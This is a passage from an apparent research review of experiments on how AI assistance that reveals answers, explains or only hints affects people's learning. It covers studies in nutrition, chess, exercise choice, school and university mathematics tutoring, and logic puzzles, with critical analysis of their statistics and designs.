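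All three designs helped people with the question in front of them, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught people significantly more than a bare verdict (p = 0.0007). Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with new participants and reached the same conclusions. They report 300 participants for this replication in some places and 270 in others, though the gender breakdown adds up to 300.

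They suggest that people who have a recommendation can act on it without thinking about the explanation, while people who have only an explanation must use it. They did not measure engagement directly, but other research makes this plausible. They cite an experiment by Dey, Karahalios and Fu (2018), in which people navigated with a map showing their location. Adding arrows showing where to turn did not help them find their way, and people without the arrows learned more about their surroundings. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes someone who asked an AI for moves in the board game Othello and then typed "now?" four times in a row. The AI gave reasons for its moves, but the conversation lasted only 68 seconds, which was probably too short for the person to absorb those reasons.

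Gajos and Mamykina tested each AI design in a separate experiment, so they never compared the designs directly. Every experiment included the verdict-only questions, however, which allows a rough comparison. Relative to those questions, the explanation alone added 0.20 to learning, while the recommendation with an explanation added 0.02. Judging from the published test statistics, these two figures differ by about 2.5 standard errors, so the difference is probably not due to chance. It could instead reflect who took part, since most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers and most in the third were paid workers. This explanation is less likely because the replication used only volunteers and had the same result.

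The screen also emphasised different things, with green arrows pointing to the explanation when there was no recommendation and to the recommended answer when there was one. Gajos and Mamykina doubt that this mattered much, because people learned from the explanations that followed a verdict even though no arrows pointed to those. This evidence is reassuring but not conclusive, because those people had already answered and had no decision to distract them from the explanation.

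The results for verdicts with explanations complicate the case for withholding answers, because they show that seeing the answer does not by itself stop people learning from an explanation. With only two meals to choose from, "not quite" gave the answer away, yet people who got a verdict and explanation learned about as much as those who got the AI's explanation alone. People in the answer-first design also chose a meal before seeing the right answer and the same explanation, but they learned much less (0.12, compared with 0.35 for a verdict and explanation). Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay more attention to feedback on their own answer than to an optional suggestion, or may take facts more seriously when they seem to come from a human expert. People may also have accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation without thinking about the reason for it.

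This also weakens the argument that cognitive forcing will build skill. In the 2021 experiment on meal photographs, the cognitive forcing designs, which included asking people for a first answer, together reduced overreliance. Gajos and Mamykina think asking for a first answer may help by making people reflect on what they already know, which would not require them to learn anything from the AI.

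### Revealed moves and warnings in chess

A warning withholds the reasoning as well as the answer. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025) describe their experiment comparing warnings with recommendations. It involved about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, the AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged such moments as important. Players also had some games without help. Chess programs are much stronger than any human player, so both kinds of help were highly accurate.

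A warning of this sort gives chess players useful information, because they have limited time and don't normally know which of their moves deserve several minutes' thought. Once warned, they can search for a strong move they would otherwise not have looked for.

Revealing the best move improved the current move more than a warning did. But on later moves without help, players who had seen the best move made more mistakes and took longer to decide, while players who had received a warning played better. Overall, players did better with either kind of help than with none. The article gives few effect sizes, but it reports that expert players gained over 70% as much from warnings as from revealed moves, and that less experienced players gained less. Revealing moves therefore seems to have helped more in the game in progress, even though it made later play worse.

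Poulidis and colleagues call this damage the "uncharted waters" effect. To find a move, a player works out what the opponent might do next and how to respond. A player who is given the move can skip this work, but then has to start thinking about an unfamiliar position once the opponent replies. One participant admitted to becoming lazy and trusting the revealed moves "without calculating". Wu and colleagues explained the poor results of their one-position hint in a similar way.

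The recommended moves may also be part of the problem. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a strong program's best move is best only if the player follows it with more strong moves. Suppose a sacrifice wins the game if the player then finds three difficult moves, with a 70% chance of finding each. The sacrifice wins only about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If a simpler move would win half the time, the player should choose that one, even though the program would recommend the sacrifice.

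Narayanan and colleagues built a chess assistant that recommends the move with the best prospects given how people are likely to continue. In a study with 20 players and 600 games, its advice improved the results of low- and mid-skill players, and for high-skill players it worked as well as a chess program's advice. This suggests that some players in Poulidis and colleagues' experiment may have struggled after a revealed move because it led to a position too hard for them. Players who received only a warning would more often have reached positions they understood, since they had chosen the moves themselves.

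Both explanations predict mistakes and slow play after a revealed move. To tell them apart, researchers could give the resulting positions to players who had received no earlier help. If those players did just as badly, the positions would be the cause. If they did better, the revealed move had probably disrupted the other players' thinking.

### Recommendations that teach

People can learn from advice that includes the answer. In an early study, *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020), 68 non-expert chess players played against a strong program on three consecutive days. Some received about 18 suggested moves a day, and others also received a reason for each move. Gajos and Mamykina cite this study as evidence that people can learn from recommendations with carefully written explanations, but add that chess players are usually thinking hard already.

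A larger, more recent experiment used a task that people had no particular reason to care about. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is a retired 62-year-old who is not very active, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes exercising indoors in a group. The AI recommends Pilates for her.

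A standard explanation for recommending Pilates to Natalie lists everything in its favour: it is gentle enough for her, it suits her goals, and she can do it indoors with other people. A *contrastive explanation* compares Pilates with a particular alternative. Many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, so the AI acknowledges that it may be better for building muscle but says that Pilates does more for flexibility. The AI leaves out what the two exercises have in common.

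To produce such explanations, Buçinca and colleagues scored how well each exercise suited each character's fitness, goals and preferences. They used two sets of weights, one learned from the choices of an exercise expert and the other from the choices of ordinary people. The expert's weights identified the best exercise, and the ordinary people's weights identified the most likely mistake. The researchers then compared the two exercises feature by feature, using the expert's weights. Here is how this might work for Natalie, with invented numbers:

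| | Intensity | Muscle | Flexibility | Setting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilates | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Resistance training | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Difference | 0 | −1 | +3 | 0 | +2 |

The difference is nonzero only for muscle and flexibility, so the explanation covers only those two. GPT-4 then turned the comparison into prose and added a little background knowledge, such as what Pilates does for flexibility.

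The analysis covered 628 people in five groups. One group had no AI, one saw standard explanations, one saw contrasts with the predicted mistake, and one saw contrasts with a randomly chosen alternative. People in the fifth group answered first and then saw a contrast with their own answer, or a standard explanation if they had agreed with the AI. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 in their assigned condition, then five more alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14 questions (71.4%). It was much less accurate than the nutrition assistant or a chess program, but far more accurate than people working alone, who got about 30% right.

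| | Right answers on the final unassisted test | Overreliance while using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Standard explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with predicted mistake | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with own answer | 43% | 59% |

After adjusting for differences in the opening test, people who saw contrasts with the predicted mistake learned significantly more than people who saw standard explanations (p = 0.02). The difference was a modest 8 percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. The two groups were about equally accurate while they had the AI (56% and 58%), so the contrasts improved learning without detectably reducing assisted performance.

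Standard explanations may also have taught people something. Their estimated advantage over no AI was 0.30 standard deviations, though it was not significant after Buçinca and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The comparison with the no-AI group is doubtful anyway, because the researchers excluded people who got fewer than 20% of their answers right, but apparently only in the groups with AI, which would tend to make those groups look better. The comparison between types of explanation is safer because the same rule applied to all the groups with AI.

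Contrastive explanations teach more than standard ones even though they cover fewer points. They add information about a tempting wrong answer and omit reasons that would not help anyone reject it. For example, someone who wrongly favours resistance training learns little from reading that Pilates takes place indoors, because resistance training can too. If the choice of alternative matters, a contrast with the learner's predicted mistake should teach more than a contrast with a random exercise. It did in the experiment, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.09), perhaps because even a random exercise was usually a reasonable choice.

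Learning more did not help people catch the AI's errors during practice. On questions the AI got wrong, people with AI were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it, and contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance. The errors were hard to catch because the AI's wrong recommendation was the mistake people were most likely to make. The alternative in the explanation was also wrong, so people who followed the comparison carefully were choosing between two wrong answers. Contrastive explanations might reduce overreliance more if the alternative were sometimes right.

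Answering first did not reduce overreliance either. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who have just read why their own answer is worse than the AI's find the AI more persuasive. These people also felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw a contrast before answering. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they learned, so self-rated competence is a poor guide to which design teaches best.

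### How much the explanation leaves to work out

Gajos and Mamykina's explanation-only design counts as a hint because the person still has to choose a meal, but it reveals more than most hints do, like the fraction solution with the last step missing. Anyone who reads that avocados are high in fat and can see avocado in one of the meals has practically been given the answer. People did at least as well on those questions as people in the other experiments did with a recommendation.

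The explanation-only design therefore gave people only slightly less information than the recommendation with an explanation, but they learned much more from it. The amount of information alone can't easily explain this difference. People may have remembered the fact better because they worked out the answer themselves, as the generation effect would suggest, or they may have learned simply because they had to read the explanation. The second possibility fits the finding that people learned just as much when they read an explanation after a verdict, with nothing left to work out. If reading is enough, a designer could keep the recommendation and find another way to get people to read the reasons.

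Gajos and Mamykina had no group that saw only the AI's recommendation, so their results can't show whether adding an explanation to it increased learning. An experiment could test this by giving one group no information, one the recommendation alone, one the explanation alone, and one both.

The design may also be harder to use when there are more than two options. Gajos and Mamykina's explanations worked because they addressed exactly the choice people faced. A doctor choosing among a dozen treatments might have any of several alternatives in mind, and a fact that rules out one of them may be irrelevant to the rest. Buçinca and colleagues suggest a version for their exercise task in which the AI makes no recommendation and instead mentions something the person may have overlooked, such as the fact that cardio helps with weight loss. Since several of the seven exercises are good cardio, this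 would leave people with much more to work out than the avocado fact did. They might learn more, or choose the wrong exercise more often.

People seem to vary in how much they learn when advice leaves them something to work out. In Gajos and Mamykina's third experiment and its replication, people who said they enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanation alone (0.39) than people who enjoy it less (0.26). The two groups did not differ significantly when an explanation followed a verdict. Among people who saw contrasts with the predicted mistake, those more willing to consider opposing views scored 52% on the final test, compared with 42% for the others.

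If people remember the facts they use from an explanation without a recommendation, they will presumably remember false ones too. Someone who learns from the AI that a fatty food is low in fat may keep making bad choices after the AI is gone, whereas accepting a wrong recommendation leads to only one bad choice. Testing with an AI that is always correct can't reveal this possible drawback.

All of these results concern the short term. Gajos and Mamykina tested learning within a few minutes, and Buçinca and colleagues tested it straight after practice. The chess players' later moves are not a test of learning, because they may show only how well a player was concentrating on that game. *Research platform overview* describes a longer trial, which is more informative about lasting skill. Over 12 weeks of training in chess clubs, students who received only warnings improved more than students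 who could also ask for the best move.

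## Tutors that hint against tutors that tell

Unlike the nutrition and chess assistants, which gave the same kind of help every time, a chatbot can vary how much it reveals in each reply. Without special instructions, it usually reveals a lot. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) classified the replies that students got from a general-purpose assistant and found that over 95% explained the material or solved the problem, while few gave hints.

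Developers who want a chatbot to hint have to instruct it to withhold answers. Many ask for *Socratic tutoring*, in which the tutor asks questions that lead the learner to the answer. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched a collection of over 800 papers and concluded that tutors with such safeguards look more promising than general-purpose chatbots. They judged only 20 of the papers to be strong evidence of cause and effect.

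### GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports the trial that researchers often cite for this view. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on exercises, and then they took a closed-book exam with problems that closely matched the exercises.

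Only the practice differed between classes. Some classes had just their textbook and notes. Others had GPT Base, a plain chat window to OpenAI's GPT-4, and others had GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to give step-by-step hints and not the answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average for the textbook group and the estimated effect of each chatbot, which together imply these scores:

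| | Textbook and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 28% | 42% | 64% |
| Practice, relative to textbook group | – | +48% | +127% |
| Exam without AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| Exam, relative to textbook group | – | −17% | −1% |

The 17% drop is about 5 percentage points, or 0.2 standard deviations. GPT Tutor avoided the drop but did not detectably raise exam scores, even though it more than doubled practice scores. Its estimated effect on the exam was −0.4 points, with a margin of error that allows for a benefit of at most about 2 points. Students who had used it still thought they had done better on the exam.

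Students using GPT Base scored lower on the practice problems than students using GPT Tutor because GPT Base was often wrong. If the chatbots had differed only in how much they revealed, students who could get the answers should have done at least as well as students who got hints. Bastani and colleagues sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its reasoning was wrong in 42% of the replies and its arithmetic in 8%. GPT Tutor's instructions included correct solutions from the teachers, the mistakes students commonly make on each problem, and advice on how to respond to those mistakes.

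GPT Tutor therefore revealed less than GPT Base, made fewer errors, and had better information about what students were likely to misunderstand. Any of these differences could have helped its students on the exam, so the trial does not isolate the effect of revealing less.

Bastani and colleagues tested whether GPT Base's errors explained its students' exam results by relating its error rate on each exercise to scores on the matching exam problem. By their estimates, on exercises that GPT Base always got right, it raised practice scores by about 36 points and GPT Tutor raised them by about 34, so the difference in accuracy seems to account for the whole gap in practice scores. On the matching exam problems, GPT Base's students scored 3.5 points below the textbook group and GPT Tutor's scored 2.9 points above it. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the gap between GPT Base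 and GPT Tutor is slightly larger than on the exam as a whole.

This supports Bastani and colleagues' conclusion that GPT Base did harm mainly because students used it as a "crutch". If its errors had caused the harm, the gap should have shrunk on the problems where it made none. But the evidence is indirect. A student misled on one exercise may also do worse on other exam problems, which a problem-by-problem comparison would miss. GPT Base's error rate also seems to reflect other features of the problems, since GPT Tutor's effect on exam scores varied with that rate too, even though GPT Tutor had the solutions and rarely made mistakes. And even where both chatbots were accurate, only GPT Tutor had the teachers' notes on common mistakes.

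Language models have become far more reliable at school mathematics since 2023, so repeating the trial with a current model would remove most of the difference in accuracy between the two chatbots. Giving both chatbots the teachers' notes would remove another difference.

### Four kinds of feedback on the same mistakes

In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) came closer to comparing hints with explanations at equal accuracy. They taught people to write equations for fencing problems. In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides *x* and *y*, and one side of length *x* has a 10-foot gate that needs no fencing. The correct equation is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

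They recruited 400 American adults online, all of whom had failed a similar problem at the start. Each person attempted three practice problems: the one about the gate, one about a yard with internal fences, and one about a pen whose sides cost different amounts per foot. After each attempt, people got one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the group to which Asher and colleagues had randomly assigned them:

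- *Correct answer*: whether they were right, and the correct equation.
- *Generic explanation*: the same, plus a ready-made explanation of the equation and a labelled diagram.
- *Personalised explanation*: the same as the generic explanation, plus two or three sentences from an AI about the person's own mistake, if they had made one.
- *Socratic tutoring*: a chat with an AI tutor that withheld the equation and asked questions until the person got it right.

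The tutor, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, had the correct equation and the ready-made explanation in its instructions. An ordinary program checked people's equations, so the tutor could not mistake a wrong equation for a right one. Nobody reviewed the tutor's messages, and some may have contained errors, but there was no difference in accuracy as large as the one between the two Turkish chatbots.

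One person began the dog daycare problem with *x* + 2*y* = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the person answered correctly. It then asked how the gate changed the amount of fencing, and the person removed a whole side. Finally, it asked whether the gate took up the whole side or only 10 feet of it, and how to write the length of that side after subtracting the opening. The person then got the equation right, but the tutor had revealed most of the reasoning in its last question.

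People in the Socratic group corrected 131 of their 206 mistakes (64%) in this way. If someone still hadn't found the correct equation after six replies, the tutor stated it and explained it step by step. Those who succeeded also got a brief explanation, and everyone in the group saw the diagram before moving on. The Socratic group therefore ended up with much the same information as the explanation groups, but later and in pieces.

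Right after the session, everyone took a test without feedback. It had three harder versions of the practice problems, one missing-side problem like the one they had failed at the start, and a challenge problem that combined several features.

| | Correct answer | Generic explanation | Personalised explanation | Socratic tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder versions of practised problems | 41% | 48% | 42% | 54% |
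| Missing side | 66% | 64% | 60% | 66% |
| Challenge problem | 46% | 41% | 36% | 42% |
| Minutes of practice | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 13.3 |

On the practised skills, the Socratic group scored 9 points higher than the average of the two explanation groups, a gain of 0.24 standard deviations (p = 0.048). Asher and colleagues had registered a prediction of no benefit, so they weren't looking for a result to support their theory. They found no significant differences between the groups on the missing-side and challenge problems.

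The headline gain is less certain than it looks, because much of it comes from the personalised group's low score. The Socratic group beat the generic-explanation group by only 6 points, which by a rough calculation is little more than one standard error. The personalised group had seen everything in the generic explanation and more. They may have done worse because they had too much to read, as Asher and colleagues suggest, or by chance.

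Neither kind of explanation reliably beat the bare answer, but the experiment could not rule out a useful benefit, so it may not contradict the meta-analyses that favour elaborated feedback. The explanation groups averaged 45% on the practised skills, compared with 41% for people who saw only the correct equation. Given the sampling error, the true difference could be anything from about 5 points against explanations to 13 points in their favour. The planned test of explanations also counted the Socratic group as receiving an explanation, and even then the advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.094).

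The Socratic group got less information early on but more of almost everything else, which is a bigger problem for the case for limited help. People in the other groups tried each problem once, read the feedback and moved on. Socratic learners could keep trying, answered smaller questions along the way, and received encouraging comments on each reply. They also practised for about six minutes longer, enough time for the other groups to have done two or three more problems at their pace of a little over two minutes each. Asher and colleagues acknowledge all this and say that their experiment compares bundles of features. They attribute the benefit to the chance to return to a problem and solve it. Within the Socratic group, people who corrected more of their mistakes did better on the test, but they may simply have been more able.

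An experiment could separate these features by letting everyone retry. For instance, it could require people who read an explanation to write the equation again from memory before going on. If they then did as well as Socratic learners, the extra attempts would matter more than withholding the answer.

Learners with the Socratic tutor also found the session less frustrating and more interesting than those who got explanations did, despite its length. This is encouraging, because designers often worry that people will resent having to think for themselves. But the chats lasted only a few minutes on each of three problems, so they required only a little patience.

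### A fixed hint or a conversation

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in which a short hint helped students less than a longer exchange. The 165 students, aged 13 to 15 and from five British secondary schools, used Eedi, a mathematics website with multiple-choice questions. When students got the first question on a topic wrong, some saw a pre-written hint about their particular mistake. Others entered a text chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked LearnLM's messages before they were sent. LearnLM was instructed to ask Socratic questions that would help students find their own mistake.

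| Share of right answers | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one question on the topic after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best evidence of learning, because students answered that question before getting any help with the new topic. Students who chatted with LearnLM did 10 points better than those who saw a hint. They also did 5.5 points better than students who chatted with a human tutor alone, but plausible values range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The figures may be less certain than they look, because each student answered many questions and one student's answers tend to be similar. The website also chose between the human tutor and LearnLM separately for each chat, so a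 student could learn from both.

Accuracy is unlikely to explain the conversation's advantage over the hint. A later review of the messages that tutors had changed found only five factual errors, out of 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted. The conversation gave students more help than the hint did and adapted it to their replies, whereas a fixed hint has nothing more to offer a student who is still stuck after reading it. The trial is therefore evidence for adding to a hint when it fails, which supporters of fuller guidance would also recommend. No group read a full explanation, so the trial can't show whether the questions taught students more than an explanation would have.

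Tutors often had to cut LearnLM's questioning short. Pacing accounted for 44.3% of their edits, and in interviews they described students who had found the answer and wanted to move on but kept getting questions from LearnLM about why it was right. Asher and colleagues had instructed their tutor to stop once the equation was correct, which may be one reason people found it less frustrating.

### The same chatbot with different instructions to students

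Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on language-model tutors in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found that few studies test whether learning lasts. Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Access*, did give a delayed test, two weeks after the last quiz in a four-week statistics course at the University of Tehran. They divided 50 students into three groups with similar early scores. During practice, one group had no chatbot, one could use GPT-4o mini freely, and one used the same chatbot after training in how to ask for reasoning and stepwise hints before final answers. Both chatbot groups used identical software, so any difference in what it revealed came from the students' requests.

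The training changed those requests. Students with guidance put the process before the answer in all their coded chats, compared with 22% for the other students. However, the guided students asked for stepwise hints in only 41% of their chats. On the final exam, taken without help, the guided group averaged about 70% and each of the other groups about 56%. With only 37 students in the analysis, the uncertainty ranges for these differences included zero.

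The way Amanlou and colleagues formed the groups further weakens the result. Before looking at the outcomes, they reassigned students according to how they had behaved in the chats, moving two from the free-use group to the guided group and two the other way. But students who ask for reasoning without any training may well be more diligent or more able. Each chatbot group in the analysis had 12 students, so if the two who joined the guided group scored 30 points higher on the exam than the two who left it, the exchange alone would widen the gap between the groups by 10 points. Amanlou and colleagues therefore describe the results as associations.

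Observational evidence from ordinary use is also inconclusive. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* found that the amount of scaffolding in an assistant's replies (how far it guided students instead of solving the problem) added almost nothing to predictions of later exam scores based on earlier achievement and the students' own behaviour in the chats. But nearly all the replies gave explanations or solutions, so there were few hints from which to detect an effect.

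### A hinting tutor that few students talked to

The largest trial of a tutor that withholds answers ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly chose one or two grades in each school to spend their daily remedial mathematics sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, using its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The tutor responded with questions and hints instead of answers. The other grades continued with their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

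Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more in mathematics over a school year. The estimated gain for a student who took part throughout the second year was 0.14. Khan emphasises the 0.14 figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He founded Khan Academy, which gave the researchers guidance and usage data but did not design or run the study. Both figures measure the effect of the whole programme, including the extra practice. Oreopoulos and Low note that Khan Academy without AI seems to produce similar gains for the same amount of practice.

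The tutor can't have contributed much if students seldom used it. In the second year, 96% of students sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the typical student sent it nothing on two-thirds of practice days and wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

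The tutor in Asher and colleagues' experiment started a conversation after every attempt, while Khanmigo mostly waited for students to write. Similar teaching methods therefore had very different chances to work in the two trials. When Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open by default in January 2026, Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students used it.

Withholding answers may have discouraged students from using Khanmigo. Chalkbeat, an education news site, reported that many of the students who did write to it sent off-topic messages or tried to get answers from it. Students might have used a tutor that gave answers more often and learned less from it, but no school in the trial had one. The result suggests that a hinting tutor may achieve little in an ordinary classroom, but it provides almost no evidence on whether hints teach better than explanations when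 students read both.

### The university trial

The most discouraging figures come from the University of Maryland. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) covers 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in courses ranging from mathematics to English. According to Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*, the researchers randomly chose 15 of the instructors to add an AI assistant to their course websites in autumn 2025. The assistant used GPT-4o and drew on each instructor's course materials.

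Among sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Across all courses, the gap was 0.29 standard deviations and only borderline significant. In the same-course comparison, students with access also participated less in online activities such as quizzes and discussions, by 0.90 standard deviations.

Although the paper calls the assistant a tutor, it mostly gave answers rather than hints. Instructors could choose between a direct-instruction mode, which gave answers immediately, and a tutor mode, which guided students towards them. Direct instruction was the default, and only two instructors had tutor mode on at the end of the term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

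Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, gives a strong reason not to add this result to the Turkish one as evidence that telling harms learning. He points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and around 40% of those used it in a single session. If the whole drop of 0.37 standard deviations came from the students who used it, they would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations on average (0.37 ÷ 0.15). That would take a middling student almost to the bottom of the class, often after one session.

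The University of Maryland's own summary, *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the assistant but did not use it. Reading the assistant's answers can't have lowered these students' grades. The assistant might have affected them indirectly, for instance if instructors who had it offered less help. The two sets of instructors may also have differed by chance. There were only 30 instructors, and one who marks strictly or sets few online quizzes lowers the grades or the recorded participation of a whole section. Bartanen considers many of the paper's main claims unsupported or wrong.

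Final grades are a poor measure of learning here because they can include homework, and students in either group could presumably use ChatGPT for that. Liu, Sweet and colleagues say their findings concern the assistant as instructors set it up and do not show what effect a more guided tutor would have. Testing that would require randomly assigning courses to the two modes and getting far more than 15% of students to use them.

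## Who decides when help arrives

Most students with access to Khanmigo or the Maryland assistant rarely asked for help. *On-demand help*, which arrives only when a person asks for it, lets people use as little or as much as they want. When people learn less after using an AI, the cause may therefore be how freely they could ask for help rather than how much each reply revealed.

On-demand help can restrict people's access to advice or tempt them to use it, depending on the alternative. In the 2021 experiment with photographs of meals, Buçinca and colleagues classed having to click a button for advice as cognitive forcing, because other participants saw the advice without clicking. In a class where other students can't get the answer at all, the same button makes help easier to get.

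### A button that reveals the best move

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested the second kind of button in a 12-week training programme for chess club members. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports 216 participants, about half of them 18 or younger. All had trained for at least a year and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

The students played against a chess program set to their level. The project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, shows what they saw. At certain critical positions, the app alerted every student that there was a best move to find. After the student moved, the app either confirmed that this was the best move or revealed the one they had missed and explained why it mattered. Some students, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move, the idea behind it, and a suggested continuation before they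 played.

Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that students without the button improved by 64% and students with it by 30%. Students with the button pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game, or once every three to four moves, by the twelfth. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the difference in performance remained when the researchers retested students weeks after the training ended. Few experiments on AI help have followed people for that long.

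The students knew the button was bad for them. One said that using it would not win games against people later. When the researchers asked what training they would choose in future, 40% of the students who had the button picked "no tips", which Glessmer reads as a wish to avoid temptation.

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher who chooses between projects and for whom ignoring a temptation takes effort. Access to AI can therefore leave the researcher worse off even if they never use it, whereas in most economic models an extra option can't hurt anyone because people can ignore it. AI can also increase the skill that the researcher acquires in the model, so theory alone doesn't settle whether a tempting help button reduces learning.

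Part of the harm in the chess trial may have come from students practicing less. Students with the button played 24% fewer training games, and many said pressing it made training less rewarding. If learning were proportional to games played, this drop would have cut the 64% gain to about 49%, which would explain a little under half of the gap between the groups.

The rest would have to come from what happened during the games. Poulidis reports that learning suffered when students asked for help with positions that were hard but within their ability. Requests on very easy or very difficult positions made little difference. Bjork's idea of desirable difficulties would predict this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than the comparison between the groups because the students chose when to ask for help.

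The button gave students more information and control over when they got it. Students who had it could see the best move before playing, whereas the others saw it only afterwards, and only at the critical positions. Students with the button might have learned just as little if the app had revealed 11 moves a game at times they didn't control. A button that only told them whether a position was critical might have done no harm. The trial is good evidence against offering this button, but INSEAD Knowledge goes further and advises organisations not to give learners unlimited control over when they get help.

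A third group could have separated the two explanations. Each student in this group would have a partner with the button and would see a revealed move whenever that partner asked for one. If the third group learned as little as their partners, the revealed moves would be the likely cause, but if they learned more, control would matter too. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) used a related design for Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles out of the way. Some people pressed a button for help, while others received it automatically after being idle for a time they had set themselves, so they also had some control.

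### The same hint at two prices

Wu and colleagues' second logic-puzzle experiment, from August 2026, comes closer to isolating the effect of how freely people can ask for help. It used much the same puzzles, three phases and always-correct AI as the first experiment. Each request revealed one object's position, but people could now ask as often as they liked.

The two groups with AI differed only in the price of a request for help, which was 0.1 points (1.5 cents) in one group and 0.18 points (2.7 cents) in the other. The analysis covered 124 people: 42 without AI, 43 with the cheaper help and 39 with the more expensive help.

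| | No AI | Dearer help | Cheaper help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests during practice | – | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Gain in reward rate, first phase to last | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle in the final test | 92 | 87 | 112 |

The gains fall as help gets easier to get, but the evidence for this is weak. Wu and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, and again set the significance threshold at 10%. Two results met it: the difference in help requests, and the smaller gain among people with easier-to-get help than among those with no AI. With two-sided tests, the published statistics imply p-values of roughly 0.14 and 0.20, so neither result would be significant. One reason is that people varied so much. Of the 82 who could ask for help, 33 never did.

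The evidence on speed is stronger. In the final test, people who had been offered cheaper help took 25 seconds longer per puzzle than those offered more expensive help (p < 0.01), and about 20 seconds longer than those without AI (p = 0.01). All three groups were about equally accurate. People with the cheaper help may have learned less, or they may have got used to working more slowly. Comparing the gains of the two AI groups would best isolate the effect of price, but by a rough calculation the difference of 0.34 is less than one standard error.

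Varying the price of help is also an imperfect way to test the effect of freedom alone, because people with cheaper help made twice as many requests. Each request revealed the same amount, so they saw twice as much of the answers. The experiment therefore measures the effect of easier access to help together with the effect of the extra information people took. To test control by itself, researchers would have to reveal the same number of positions to everyone and vary who chose when to reveal them.

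Wu and colleagues also asked which behaviour during practice went with learning. They used each person's speed and accuracy to estimate their ability before and after practice, and modelled the change as

gain in ability = *a* + *b* × initial ability + *c* × solo share + individual variation.

People who worked for a larger share of their time before making any request (the solo share) tended to improve more (coefficient *c* = 0.125, 95% range 0.002 to 0.246). When the researchers replaced the solo share with the number of requests, the coefficient was almost exactly zero. This suggests that someone who asks for six positions after thinking hard about each puzzle should improve more than someone who asks for six straight away, even though both make the same number of requests.

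The model barely supports this idea, although it is plausible. The range for the number of requests is −0.122 to 0.124, so the harm from asking more often could be about as large as the benefit of working alone. When the researchers added the price groups to the model, the range for the solo share widened to include zero. The solo share also predicted the results of people left out of the fitting only slightly better than the number of requests did. And because people chose how long to work alone, the result is open to the same objection as the comparison of heavy and light users in the first puzzle experiment.

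### Choosing hints and choosing answers

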